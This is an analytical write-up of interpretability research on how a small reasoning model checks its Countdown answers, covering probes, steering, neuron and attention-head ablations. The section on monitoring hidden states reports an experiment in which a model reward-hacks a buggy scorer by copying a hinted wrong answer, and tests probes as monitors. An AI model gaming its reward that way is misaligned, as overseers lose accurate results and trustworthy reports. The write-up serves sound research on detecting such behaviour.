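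It's also unclear how the model recognizes a wrong result. It may write "not" by default, unless a match signal reaches the verdict. This would explain why the model treated correct results as failures when the heads were ablated, and why, in the puzzle with target 62, the ablated model still rejected the wrong results 74 and 84 in the usual words. But the model may also have heads that respond specifically to a difference between the result and the target. Such heads would also explain why it still rejected 74 and 84, and Lee and colleagues could easily have missed them because they selected heads by their attention after correct results.

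## How success and failure are represented and written into the output

The target-attending heads can carry information about a match, but the model still has to turn that information into a word. Lee and colleagues looked for this step in the later layers, starting with the words the hidden states favour just before a verdict.

### Words that appear before the verdict

The table shows the words with the highest average logit-lens probabilities in some of the last ten layers. The averages are over 300 samples, taken at the point where the model is about to write "this" or "not". The probability for "yes" combines the versions with and without a space in front. The Chinese word 不符合 means "does not conform".

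| Layer | After a correct sum | After a wrong sum |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | "SUCCESS" 0.68 | 不符合 0.16 |
| 29 | "SUCCESS" 0.44, "OK" 0.15 | 不符合 0.15 |
| 31 | "yes" 0.98 | "not" 0.14 |
| 32 | "yes" 0.74, "this" 0.10 | "not" 0.13 |
| 33 | "this" 0.50, "yes" 0.43 | "not" 0.21 |
| 34 | "this" 0.74, "yes" 0.22 | "not" 0.24 |
| 35 | "this" 0.86, "yes" 0.12 | "not" 0.22 |
| 36 | "this" 0.98, "yes" 0.02 | "not" 0.25 |

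After a correct sum, "SUCCESS" becomes the most probable word at layer 27, nine layers before the end. By layer 31, "yes" has nearly all the probability, which shifts to "this" over the next five layers. The trained model doesn't normally write "SUCCESS" or "yes" at this point, so these words are unlikely to be early guesses at the next token. More likely, the hidden state first represents something like a positive answer, and the last layers convert it into the word the format requires.

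The lens shows no sign of success before layer 27. At layer 26 the top token is an ellipsis with a closing bracket, and "not" ranks above any word for success. The model may still have compared the numbers much earlier, in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

Words for success are mostly English and words for failure are often Chinese. Lee and colleagues point out this pattern but don't explain it.

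After the opening bracket of a failed attempt, the model almost always writes "not", so we would expect the probability of "not" to be near 1 at the last layer, as it is for "this" after a correct sum, but it is only 0.25. The next most likely tokens at that layer are a blank, at 0.18, and the digits 2 and 3, at 0.05 each, while "=" and "(" are among the leading tokens a few layers earlier. These tokens usually come next in the middle of a calculation or just after it, so some of the averaged states may come from those positions instead of from the bracket. The averages would then understate the probability of "not" after a wrong sum. The same tokens appear, with the same values at the last layer, when Lee and colleagues switch off attention heads after correct sums, so that result is uncertain in the same way.

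### A probe for the verdict

A linear probe can pick up information that the logit lens misses. Lee and colleagues trained one for each layer, using 327,680 hidden states. They labeled a state 1 if the model's verdict was "this" and 0 if it was "not".

Each probe has two vectors, W[0] for "not" and W[1] for "this". It takes the dot product of each vector with the hidden state and converts the two results into probabilities the same way the model converts its logits. On another 512 examples, accuracy usually stayed above 90 percent after the first few layers. *Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero One Step at a Time*, a February 2025 blog post about the same project, reports nearly perfect accuracy from the fourth layer on.

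The probe's 90 percent accuracy is hard to judge because neither account gives the proportion of examples that were "this". In the puzzle with target 28, four of the five verdicts are "not", so a probe that always answered "not" would be right 80 percent of the time.

W[0] and W[1] also end up pointing in opposite directions, apart from what remains of their random starting values. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two dot products, so in ordinary training each example moves the two vectors by equal amounts in opposite directions. The probe therefore measures "solved" versus "not solved" along a single direction.

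### A judgement or just the coming word

A probe could reach this accuracy by detecting either a judgement about the sum or just the word the model is about to write. The labels can't distinguish between the two because they are based on the word the model writes next. For example, if the model rejects a correct solution, the label is 0 even though the sum reached the target.

The blog post and the paper also differ on which token the probe reads, which affects how to interpret its accuracy. According to the blog post, the states come from the opening bracket, where the next token is the verdict, so a probe could do well by reading the model's next-token prediction. The paper describes the states as coming from just before the bracket, once the model has produced its result. The next token there is "(" whether the sum is right or wrong, so a probe that succeeds must be using something else.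 In one example from the same project, the logit lens showed words like "success" at this earlier token, so the information seems to be available before the bracket.

According to the blog post, the probe's vectors are probably just combinations of synonyms for "correct" and "incorrect". The vocabulary words closest to the vectors partly support this. Near the end of the network, W[1] is close to "Successful", "Exactly" and "Yes", and W[0] is close to Chinese words for "incorrect" and "should not". But W[1] is also close to "EqualTo" at one layer, and W[0] to "≠" at several, which would fit a comparison between two numbers. Some of the other nearby words, such as "Weinstein", look like noise.

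The model's mistakes could settle this. For example, researchers could collect results of 28 that the model marks "(not 28)" and check whether the probe's output matches the arithmetic or the word "not". The model rarely makes this mistake, but switching off attention heads produces hundreds of examples.

Probes can predict the verdict with high accuracy well before layer 17, which contains the three heads whose removal disables the check. The model could be comparing its attempt with the target earlier, since some target-attending heads are in layers 3 to 5. Alternatively, the early probes may rely on cues that tend to accompany success, such as the kind of expression the model is trying. Researchers could test for such cues by changing the target in the prompt while keeping the attempt the same.

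Researchers have used probes to find related signals in other models. For example, Sun, Dong and colleagues found in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* that the hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions diverge late in the reasoning. But as *ChainSearch* (2026) points out, predicting correctness from hidden states doesn't establish that the same direction can guide a model to a correct solution. Researchers have to test that by changing the hidden states and observing the effect.

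### Pushing the model towards "solved"

Lee and colleagues did this by adding W[1] to the hidden states after wrong sums, a method called steering. At each layer from 24 to 36, they scaled the probe's vector to length 1 and added 20 times the result:

new state = old state + 20 × W[1] / |W[1]|

The pushes add up across layers. If the vectors from all thirteen layers pointed in the same direction, the total push would have a length of 260. According to the blog post, the researchers steered the model at every third opening bracket, which left the first two attempts at each puzzle unchanged.

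In one puzzle, the numbers were 60, 62, 12 and 34 and the target was 68. Without steering, the model's third attempt was 60 + 62 - 34 + 12. It subtracted 34 twice, got 66 instead of 100, and wrote "(not 68)". With steering, it got 66 in the same way but wrote "exactly!" and presented the expression as the solution. Its final answer was 60 + 62 - 32 + 12, which uses 32, a number that wasn't in the puzzle.

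In another puzzle, with target 46, the steered model wrote "52! Yes, we got it!" and submitted an expression equal to 52.

The result was different in the third example, where the numbers were 30, 90, 27 and 19, the target was 74, and the model's third attempt gave 52. The steered model wrote "52! Indeed," and repeated the calculation. But then it wrote that it would try another combination, repeated the same one, and added "No luck". With steering at every step from the third bracket on, the model instead wrote "(maybe it works!)" and then got stuck repeating "Yes! It works!".

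The model didn't write its usual "(this works)" in any of these examples. W[1] therefore seems to promote agreement in general, not the particular word "this". In the three examples where the researchers steered only at every third bracket, the bracket is also missing. This suggests they added the vector at the last digit of the result, one token earlier than the blog post describes.

It's less clear that steering made the model treat the puzzle as solved. In the first two puzzles, the model stopped searching and submitted an answer, but it may have done so only because an answer naturally follows the words "Yes, we got it!" According to the blog post, writing "exactly!" into the model's text would probably have had the same effect. The retraction in the third puzzle also suggests that the vector changed what the model wrote at one point without creating a lasting record of success.

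This evidence is qualitative and comes from three puzzles. Lee and colleagues didn't compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length. They say that adding W[0] can make the model reject a solution it has found, but all their printed examples use W[1]. They describe steering as a tangential experiment and use it mainly to support their choice of the probe as a guide to the MLP layers.

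### Output vectors for success and failure

The model has 11,008 GLU neurons in each layer and 396,288 in all, which is too many to inspect by hand. Lee and colleagues therefore ranked each layer's output vectors by their cosine similarity to that layer's probe vectors. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they point in opposite directions. The 50 output vectors most similar to W[1] are the layer's valid vectors, and the 50 most similar to W[0] are its invalid vectors.

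This ranking always produces 50 vectors, even if none of them is very similar to the probe. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B have 2,048 dimensions. If the output vectors pointed in random directions, their similarity to the probe would typically be within about 0.02 of zero, and the 50 highest similarities among the 11,008 vectors would still all be above roughly 0.06. Lee and colleagues don't report the similarities, so the best evidence that the top 50 match the probe by more than chance is the words they promote.

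To find those words, they compared each output vector with the vectors for the words in the vocabulary. They then did the same with each output vector multiplied by -1. The table gives four examples, with some of the words translated from Chinese.

| Output vector | Set | Words it promotes | Words its reverse promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 29, neuron 6676 | valid | "yes", "exactly", "Yep" | "neither", "not quite" |
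| Layer 30, neuron 8233 | valid | "correctly", "accurately", "conform" | "wrong", "incorrect", "invalid" |
| Layer 27, neuron 4971 | invalid | "failed", "inefficient", "disadvantage" | "successfully", "smooth" |
| Layer 27, neuron 9766 | invalid | "impossible", "neither", "doesn't exist" | "might", "maybe" |

Most of the vectors with a recognisable meaning are in the second half of the network, where words for success and failure also appear in the logit lens. Their meanings are much broader than the Countdown task requires. A neuron that promotes both "failed" and "inefficient" seems to represent a negative evaluation of almost anything, rather than the specific fact that two numbers differ. These neurons therefore more plausibly help the model express a verdict than compare its result with the target.

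### Switching off the valid vectors

An ablation experiment supports this view. Lee and colleagues set the valid vectors' contributions to zero and applied the logit lens again to 300 correct sums. "This" remained the most likely word at the last layer, but its probability fell.

The probability fell from 0.98 to 0.70 according to the paper's text, but to 0.54 according to its main figure. A longer version of the figure in the appendix shows 0.54 at layer 35 and 0.70 at layer 36, so the main figure seems to be off by one layer and 0.70 is probably correct. The longer figure's caption lists 0.51 for "this" and 0.49 for "not", which doesn't match the numbers in the figure.

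If 0.70 is correct, the model hardly changed its verdict at all. Nearly all the lost probability went to "yes", which rose to 0.28 at the last layer, while "not" reached only 0.01. "This" and "yes" together still had a probability of 0.98. The main effect was to delay the change from one positive word to the other:

| Layer | "this", intact model | "this", valid vectors off |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
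| 34 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 35 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The earlier words for success also remained, though some became weaker. "SUCCESS" fell from 0.68 to 0.49 at layer 27 but rose from 0.44 to 0.53 at layer 29. The valid vectors seem to strengthen a positive verdict and help express it with the right word, but the verdict doesn't depend on them alone. The vectors also need attention heads to become active. *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* reports that, in the puzzle with target 62, turning off the attention heads deactivated the vectors for "success".

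Lee and colleagues then ran their ablation test on 300 solved problems. They first switched off 50 valid vectors in each of layers 18 to 36, then switched off 50 invalid vectors per layer as well. They describe these sets as 0.45 and 0.9 percent of all the output vectors, but those percentages would be correct if the vectors came from all 36 layers. Fifty vectors in each of 19 layers make 950, or about 0.24 percent of the total, and the larger set is about 0.48 percent.

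Neither ablation matched the nearly perfect success rate of switching off attention heads. But the model failed to accept its correct solutions more often when both the valid vectors and the vectors that promote "failed" were off than when only the valid vectors were off. This is surprising, because removing vectors that promote "failed" should make it easier for the model to accept a solution.

### Why removing "failure" vectors weakens success

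Lee and colleagues attribute this result to SiLU's effect on inactive neurons. After a correct sum, the neurons with invalid vectors are mostly inactive, but SiLU leaves many of them slightly below zero. With a gate reading of -2 and an up reading of 1, for instance, the activation is about -0.24, so the layer adds a little of the neuron's "failure" vector in reverse. In many cases the reversed vector points towards words such as "successfully", so the inactive neuron slightly promotes them.

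Small contributions from many inactive neurons can add up. Suppose 50 inactive invalid neurons in a layer all have this activation, and each has an output vector of length 1 pointing exactly towards failure. Together they push the hidden state 12 units towards success. Suppose also that the active valid neurons add 30 units, and that the model accepts the solution by writing "this" whenever the total is above 10. Normally, the total is 42 and the model accepts the solution. If the valid neurons are set to zero, the total is 12 and the model still accepts it. If the invalid neurons are also set to zero, the total is 0 and the model writes "not".

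The up reading matters as well, because a gated neuron multiplies SiLU's output by it, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes. A negative up reading reverses the sign of the activation. For a neuron with a "failure" vector, there are four cases:

| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation | Effect of a "failure" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
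| -2 | 1 | -0.24 | small push towards success |
| -2 | -1 | 0.24 | small push towards failure |
| 2 | -3 | -5.28 | large push towards success |
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | large push towards failure |

Inactive neurons therefore help success only if their up readings are mostly positive. If half were positive and half negative, with similar sizes, their effects would cancel out. A neuron with a negative activation is not necessarily inactive. In the third row, the gate is fully open and the neuron contributes strongly in the reverse direction.

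The size of the gate reading matters too. SiLU reaches its minimum of about -0.28 when the gate reading is near -1.3, and it returns almost to zero for strongly negative readings (about -0.0005 at -10). So unless the up reading is very large, a neuron contributes noticeably in reverse only when its gate reading is mildly negative.

The reversed vectors also need to have a useful meaning. In layer 27, reversing the vector for neuron 4971 changes "failed" to "successfully", but reversing the vector for neuron 9766 changes "impossible" to "maybe". Reversed vectors push towards the probe's "solved" end partly because of how Lee and colleagues chose the original vectors. W[0] and W[1] point in roughly opposite directions, so an output vector similar to W[0] becomes similar to W[1] when reversed. This method doesn't guarantee that the reversed vector will promote words such as "successfully", so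 that part of the finding is more informative.

A simpler explanation would be that switching off 100 vectors per layer does more damage than switching off 50, whatever their meaning. Lee and colleagues used random controls for the attention heads but report none for the GLU neurons. An early test from the same project, on a single example, gives some evidence against this explanation. Switching off more than 50 valid vectors per layer made little further difference, but also switching off the invalid vectors had a clear effect. The probability of "this" just before the last layer's MLP fell from 0.97 to 0.15, compared with 0.08 for "not". After the last layer, "this" was still the most likely word.

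Recording the activations of the invalid neurons after correct sums would directly test the SiLU explanation. If most are slightly negative and come from slightly closed gates, the explanation holds. With the valid vectors already off, researchers could then set only those negative activations to zero and check whether that change alone weakens "this".

### Monitoring hidden states

Lee and colleagues present their work as a step towards monitoring what a model computes, since its written reasoning may not show this accurately. The success and failure signals in the Countdown model are encouraging because simple tools can find them. But a monitor is useful only if it detects something that people couldn't learn more easily from the text.

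In July 2026 an experimenter tested this in a case of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward to score well without doing the task. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, is a smaller relative of the Countdown model and was trained with GRPO to evaluate arithmetic expressions. The experimenter put a bug in the scoring program so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus.

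At first the model did not discover the bug, so training had nothing to reinforce. The experimenter then put the wrong but accepted value in the prompt as a hint, added an example that copied such a hint, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. Its true accuracy fell from 64 percent to zero.

A linear probe detected the copied answers almost perfectly, as measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen copied answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

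| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe averaged over the answer's tokens, best layer | AUC 0.998 |
| Size of the answer alone | AUC 0.98 |
| Model's own output probability | AUC 0.91 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | AUC 0.54 |
| Probe before the model starts to answer | AUC 0.565 |
| Checking whether the answer equals the hint | 100% correct |

The probe's advantage over shuffled labels shows that it detected a real signal, but simply comparing the answer with the hint worked as well and required no access to the hidden states. The probe also gave no early warning, since it performed close to chance before the model began its answer.

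The experimenter then tried to produce a hack that was harder to spot. The scoring program now rejected answers without several lines of working, but it didn't check whether the working was correct. A model could have earned the reward by writing plausible steps and then copying the hint, which a probe might have helped detect. The model never learned to do this. It calculated the answers itself, and its accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent.

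These were single training runs of one very small model, and a larger model might produce disguised hacks that did not appear here. Still, the result shows that high probe accuracy alone is a weak reason to monitor hidden states, especially on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Countdown is such a task. The model writes its verdict within a token or two of the state that the probe reads, and a few lines of code can compare its result with the target. A probe would be more useful if it could detect disagreement between the hidden state and the text, such as when the hidden state represents a failure but the model writes "(this works)". The Countdown probe isn't well suited to this because its labels are the model's own written verdicts, so it is trained to match the text. Researchers could instead label each attempt by whether its written result equals the target, then look for cases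 where the probe and the written verdict disagree.

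## How three attention heads switch the verdict

Most of the target-attending heads come earlier in the network than the valid vectors with a recognisable meaning. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed that the heads activate the valid neurons, which are the GLU neurons that write the valid vectors. They used this idea to narrow the 33 heads to three in layer 17 (L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10). The model rejects nearly all of its correct solutions when only these three heads are switched off.

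### The states that activate a neuron

Lee and colleagues describe the link with a term from neuroscience. A neuron's receptive field is the set of hidden states that make its activation positive. For a neuron with gate row g and up row u, that is every state x for which

σ(g · x) × (u · x) > 0

The shared field of a group of neurons is the set of hidden states that activate all of them at once. Lee and colleagues call the shared field of the valid neurons a polytope, a region with flat sides, and claim that the hidden state enters it when the model has verified its solution. The target-attending heads would move the state into this region in Countdown, but different components might do so in other tasks.

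SiLU divides its input by a positive number, so the result keeps the same sign. The activation is therefore positive when the gate and up readings are both positive or both negative. The two cases give two wedges of states on opposite sides of the origin, rather than the single region that the word "polytope" suggests.

Suppose the gate row is (1, 0) and the up row is (0, 1), so the two readings are the two coordinates of the state. The state (3, 1) gives an activation of about 2.86, and (-1, -3) gives about 0.81, so both are in the receptive field. The point halfway between them, (1, -1), gives about -0.73 and is outside it. A convex region contains every point between any two of its points, so this field isn't convex and therefore isn't a polytope in the usual sense.

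A ReLU neuron doesn't have this problem because it takes a single reading. Its field is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and any number of such fields overlap in a convex region. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves more generally that if activation functions are made of straight pieces, and we fix which piece each neuron is on, the matching inputs form a convex polytope. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) labels such regions by whether each neuron is above or below its threshold. But a gated neuron multiplies two readings, and the product is positive whether both are positive or both are negative. The 50 valid neurons in one layer can therefore satisfy this condition in 2^50 ways, or about 10^15, each with its own convex region.

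The claim holds if restricted to the region where every gate and up reading is positive. This region is convex, and it contains the strong activations because a neuron with a negative gate reading has an activation at most about 0.28 times the size of its up reading. Doubling a state doesn't change the sign of any reading, so the region is unbounded, and "cone" would be a better name than "polytope".

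Even then, the evidence doesn't fully support the claim. A state is outside the shared field if even one valid neuron has a negative activation, although one neuron would hardly affect the verdict. Lee and colleagues don't report how often all the valid neurons are active after correct sums or after wrong ones. The valid neurons are also spread over many layers, and each layer reads a different hidden state, so there is no single state to test against all their fields. The rest of the argument needs only the weaker claim that the heads make the valid neurons more active after a correct sum.

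### Scoring a head by its weights

To find out which heads do this, Lee and colleagues gave each target-attending head a score based only on the model's weights. A head's value and output matrices combine into one matrix, M = W_O W_V, which converts the state of the token the head reads into the vector it writes. The score is

score = average over the valid neurons of σ(g M) · (u M)

where g and u are again a neuron's gate and up rows.

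In Qwen2.5-3B, g and u are rows of 2,048 numbers and M is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, so g M and u M are also rows of 2,048 numbers. (The paper lists M as a vector of 2,048 numbers, but the product of the two matrices can't be a vector.) SiLU applies to each entry of g M separately, and the dot product of the result with u M gives one number per neuron.

Suppose the head puts all its attention on a token whose state is 1 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others. The matching entries of g M and u M are the gate and up readings that the head's output would produce in a neuron. Applying σ to the gate reading and multiplying the result by the up reading gives the neuron's activation. The score sums these activations over all 2,048 coordinates and averages the totals over the neurons.

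The table shows how this works with two coordinates and the neuron from the earlier example. All three heads write nothing when they read (0, 1).

| Head | Output when it reads (1, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.76 |
| B | (2, -1) | -1.76 |
| C | (-2, -1) | 0.24 |

Head A opens the gate and gives a positive up reading, so it activates the neuron. Head B also opens the gate but gives a negative up reading, so the neuron writes its vector with the opposite sign. Head C reaches the other wedge and activates the neuron weakly.

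Real hidden states mix many coordinates, whose values can be positive or negative. If head A reads (-1, 0) instead of (1, 0), it writes (-2, -1) and the activation falls from 1.76 to 0.24. The score therefore measures how well a head's weights fit the neurons in general, not what the head writes when it reads the target.

It leaves out several other things that affect the neurons:

- The model rescales the hidden state before each MLP layer reads it, so the effect of a head's output depends on everything else in the state.
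- A head in layer 17 reaches a neuron in layer 30 only after the layers in between have added to the state, and they may strengthen or cancel its contribution.
- Two heads may activate a neuron together that neither activates alone, but the score treats each head separately.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications. The formula also doesn't account for layer order, although a head in layer 22 can't affect a neuron in layer 18.

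### Where the score comes from

The score adapts an earlier measure, the composition score, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, part of the Transformer Circuits Thread. It estimates how much a later component reads of what an earlier one writes. If W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of the two components, it is

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖)

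where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. Elhage and colleagues also subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, most pairs of heads scored lower than random matrices. Only one head in the first layer had a substantial link to heads in the second, and this link turned out to be the one that creates induction heads.

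Lee and colleagues don't divide by the size of the matrices or subtract a random baseline. If head A's weights doubled its output to (4, 2), its score would rise from 1.76 to 7.86, while its composition score would stay the same. One reason to count size is that a head that writes a longer vector has more influence on the hidden state. But without a baseline, it's hard to tell whether a high score is higher than chance.

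Composition scores have also proved unreliable in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested them on GPT-2 small, using pairs of heads that earlier work had shown to interact when the model completes a sentence with the right name. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The signal became clear only when the researchers split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction. One part of one head then stood out from the head's other parts by five standard deviations.

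The Countdown score uses whole matrices, so it may be just as noisy. It's best used to choose which heads to test, with the ablations serving as evidence.

### Removing heads until the check fails

Lee and colleagues ranked the target-attending heads by their scores, using 200 valid neurons, and switched them off one at a time, starting with the highest. They stopped when the model no longer validated any of its correct solutions. This took only three heads (L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10), about 0.5 percent of the model's 576. In the main test on 300 problems, switching off these three worked almost as well as switching off all 33.

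The first version of the paper had no random control for this result. The revised version adds the baseline of three random heads, but shows the rates only as bars, without exact percentages. A random set of three has only about a 16 percent chance of including any target-attending head. This control can therefore show that the check doesn't fail whenever the model loses three heads, but not that these three are special among the 33 target-attending heads. Lee and colleagues could have tested that by drawing the random sets from those 33.

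According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the 16 heads in each layer of this model share two sets of key and value weights. Heads 8 to 15 use the same set, so L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14 all extract the same information from any token they read, and could plausibly partly replace one another. They differ in which tokens they attend to and how they write the information into the hidden state. The other five heads that use this set would make a strict control, since they extract the same information too.

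### What happens to the valid neurons

Lee and colleagues also found that switching off the three heads made the activations of most of the top valid neurons fall sharply, to near zero or below. This fits the proposal that the heads activate these neurons, and extends the result in *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* from 29 heads to three.

But the valid neurons would probably also become less active if the heads had no direct link to them. The heads might send their information to another component, which determines whether the attempt succeeded and then activates the valid neurons. Any intervention that makes the model treat a solution as a failure should reduce the activity of neurons that promote "success". Researchers could test for a direct link by removing the heads' output only from the input to the valid neurons.

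The valid neurons also can't account for the heads' whole effect. After a correct sum, the model still favours "this" with the valid vectors off, but writes "not" with the heads off. The path from the heads through the valid neurons to "success" is therefore at most part of the mechanism, and much of the heads' influence must reach the verdict in other ways, such as through later attention heads or neurons outside the valid set.

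### Seven ways to choose the heads

Lee and colleagues tried six other ways of ordering the heads and, for each, recorded how many they had to remove before the check failed completely. They counted partial successes as failures of the check.

Four of the seven orders use the score with different numbers of valid neurons. One ranks the heads by how strongly they attend to the target. Another ranks them by how similar their weights are to the average gate and up weights of the valid neurons, and the last by how similar they are to the probe. The table shows where the three layer-17 heads appear in each list, assuming the paper lists heads in order of removal.

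| Order | Heads removed | L17H14 | L17H11 | L17H10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 50 neurons | 15 | 15th | 8th | 7th |
| Score, 100 neurons | 6 | 5th | 6th | 4th |
| Score, 200 neurons | 3 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Score, 300 neurons | 12 | 1st | 6th | 12th |
| Attention to the target | 8 | 1st | absent | 2nd |
| Similarity to gate and up weights | 17 | 11th | 15th | absent |
| Similarity to the probe | 17 | 9th | 5th | 6th |

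For the score with 100 neurons, the paper gives the number of heads as 100 but lists only six. There were only 33 candidate heads, so 100 is probably a misprint for six.

L17H14 is in every set, and each set also includes at least one of the other two. In each of the first four rows, the check fails completely only when the last of the three layer-17 heads is removed. With 50 neurons, for example, the model still validated some solutions after Lee and colleagues had removed 14 heads, including L17H10 and L17H11, and stopped only when they also removed L17H14. The last head removed was L17H11 with 100 neurons and L17H10 with 300.

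This is good evidence that the three heads matter, and it suggests that they back one another up. In at least one removal order for each head, that head was the last of the three left and the model could still validate some solutions. It may have validated only a few, though, because a single one was enough for the removal to continue.

The table also partly makes up for the missing control. Besides the successful set, it contains six sets of three target-attending heads (the first three in each of the other orders), and none was enough to make the check fail completely. One of these sets even included L17H14 and L17H10, along with a head from layer 13.

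The last three rows are harder to fit to a simple account. Removing heads in order of attention disabled the check while L17H11 was still in place, and removing them in order of similarity to the gate and up weights did so while L17H10 was still in place. So keeping either head isn't always enough to keep the check working, and removing several others can have the same effect as removing one of these two. In the order based on the probe, all three heads were gone by the ninth step, but the check didn't fail completely until the seventeenth. If removing the three is enough, removing them along with six others should be enough too. Perhaps some of those six normally push the model towards "not", so removing them made it easier for the model to accept a solution. Or perhaps only one or two solutions out of hundreds still passed.

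### Choosing the smallest set afterwards

Switching the verdict takes 15 heads when the score uses 50 valid neurons, 6 when it uses 100, 3 when it uses 200 and 12 when it uses 300. The method gives no reason to choose 200 in advance, so the three-head result is the best of several attempts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this by writing "as few as three" and saying that other choices give other sets of heads.

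The way the heads were selected doesn't cast much doubt on the ablation result. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they chose the heads on the same 300 problems they used for the test. If they did, the ablation's success rate may be slightly too high. But if the model could still validate 1 percent of its solutions without the three heads, it would validate none of the 300 only about 5 percent of the time, so luck could make a nearly complete failure look complete but couldn't create the effect.

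Because of how the three heads were selected, we can't conclude from their small number that the check consists of only three heads, or that the score identified the heads that contribute most. If the score measured each head's contribution well, adding more valid neurons to the average shouldn't move L17H10 from third place to twelfth. Testing every set of three target-attending heads would show more directly whether this set is unique. There are 5,456 such sets, few enough to try on a model of this size.

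### A necessary component

Lee and colleagues claim to have found a necessary component of verification, and the evidence supports this if that component is the three heads as a group. No single head appears to be necessary, because the model could still validate some solutions without it. A full circuit would also include the parts that supply these heads with information and the parts that turn their output into "this" or "not".

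Setting the heads' output to zero also changes the input to every later layer, so later heads may attend to different tokens. Elhage and colleagues handled a similar problem in their two-layer model by recording all the attention patterns from a normal run and making the model reuse them during the ablation. In Countdown, researchers could switch off the three heads while keeping the later heads' attention fixed. If the model still wrote "not", the three heads would have to affect the verdict through the content of their output rather than by changing where later heads attend.

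Nobody has tested whether the three heads are sufficient to produce a positive verdict. Researchers could test this with activation patching. With a target of 28, they could take the heads' outputs from the attempt that reaches 28 and insert them after the attempt that reaches 34. If the model then wrote "(this works)", the heads would be sufficient. If it still wrote "(not 28)", the check would also need information from other parts of the model. The closest existing experiment used the probe to steer the model, but it added a vector to layers 24 to 36, well after these heads, so it doesn't show what information the heads carry.

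Merullo and colleagues ran this kind of two-way test in GPT-2 small, on heads that influence which of two names in a sentence a later head avoids. Removing the most important part of one such head usually weakened the later head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 percent. They then replaced a head's output with a vector along the single direction that this part writes. By changing the vector's length and sign, they could make the later head avoid either name, regardless of which one the sentence repeated. Random heads and other parts of the same heads didn't have this effect. If L17H14 writes a match signal along one direction, adding that signal in the same way should make the Countdown model accept a wrong sum, and removing it should make the model reject a correct one.

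## Whether the check recomputes the sum or only matches numbers

The Countdown model needs its target-attending heads to accept a solution, but it could be checking in either of two ways. It could compare the result it has just written with the target (matching), or it could work out the expression again and compare that value with the target (recomputing). Both methods give the same verdict whenever the model's arithmetic is right, so only arithmetic mistakes can distinguish them. The ablation test can't do this because the intact model had solved all 300 of the test's problems correctly.

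### A right expression with a wrong result

Lee and colleagues print unsteered traces for four puzzles, with 19 attempts in all. Five of the attempts contain arithmetic slips:

| Target | Expression | Written result | True value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 40 - 14 - 20 | -10 | 6 | (not 28) |
| 46 | 87 - 38 - 3 | 113 | 46 | (not 46) |
| 68 | 60 - 62 + 12 + 34 | 100 | 44 | (not 68) |
| 68 | 60 + 62 - 12 - 34 | 40 | 76 | (not 68) |
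| 68 | 60 + 62 - 34 + 12 | 66 | 100 | (not 68) |

In four of the five rows, the written result and the true value both differ from the target, so either method would produce "not". In the other row, the model miscalculated 87 - 38 - 3 as 113 and rejected it, although it equals the target, 46. A check that recomputed the sum correctly would have accepted this solution, while one that only compared 113 with 46 would have rejected it.

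The rest of this trace suggests that the check doesn't cover the working either. On the next line the model wrote 87 - 38 = 49, which is correct and contradicts the 116 it had just given for the same subtraction. Subtracting 3 would have given 46, but the model added 3 to get 52, wrote the same attempt again, and moved on to 87 + 38 - 3. It never returned to its first expression.

The model's last attempt was 38 + 38 - 3 = 73, which uses 38 twice and leaves out 87, although the prompt allows each number only once. The model marked this "(not 46)", like any other failed attempt. Because 73 misses the target, the model would probably have marked it the same way even if it had noticed the broken rule. An expression that breaks the rule but reaches the target would better show whether the model checks the rule.

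The simplest reading is that the check compares the written result with the target and catches neither arithmetic slips nor broken rules. This rests on one trace, in which only one verdict separates the two methods. The model might have recomputed the sum and made the same mistake twice, or it might accept a solution only if both the written result and a recomputed value equal the target. Researchers could test this by editing the text before the bracket so that, with a target of 28, the model continues from 40 + 14 - 20 = 54 - 20 = 28. A matching check would accept this, but a recomputing check would reject it because the correct result is 34.

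### How other small models judge a worked sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues ran a test of this kind on four other models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a word problem, such as one where Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, followed by a worked solution. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model must continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The solution gives the sum twice, once in an equation (5 + 8 = 13) and once in a final sentence (Jane has 13 apples). The researchers put a wrong number in one of the two places.

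The test uses eight templates, with 6,000 pairs of prompts generated from each template for each type of error. Each pair contains a faulty solution and a correct one, and the model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Always answering "valid" would therefore score zero, and guessing at random would score about 25 percent.

To find the parts responsible, Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. The two Qwen models they studied have 84,715 edges at each token, too many to patch one at a time, so the method estimates the effect of each patch from a slope:

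estimated effect = (activation with the error - activation without it) × slope

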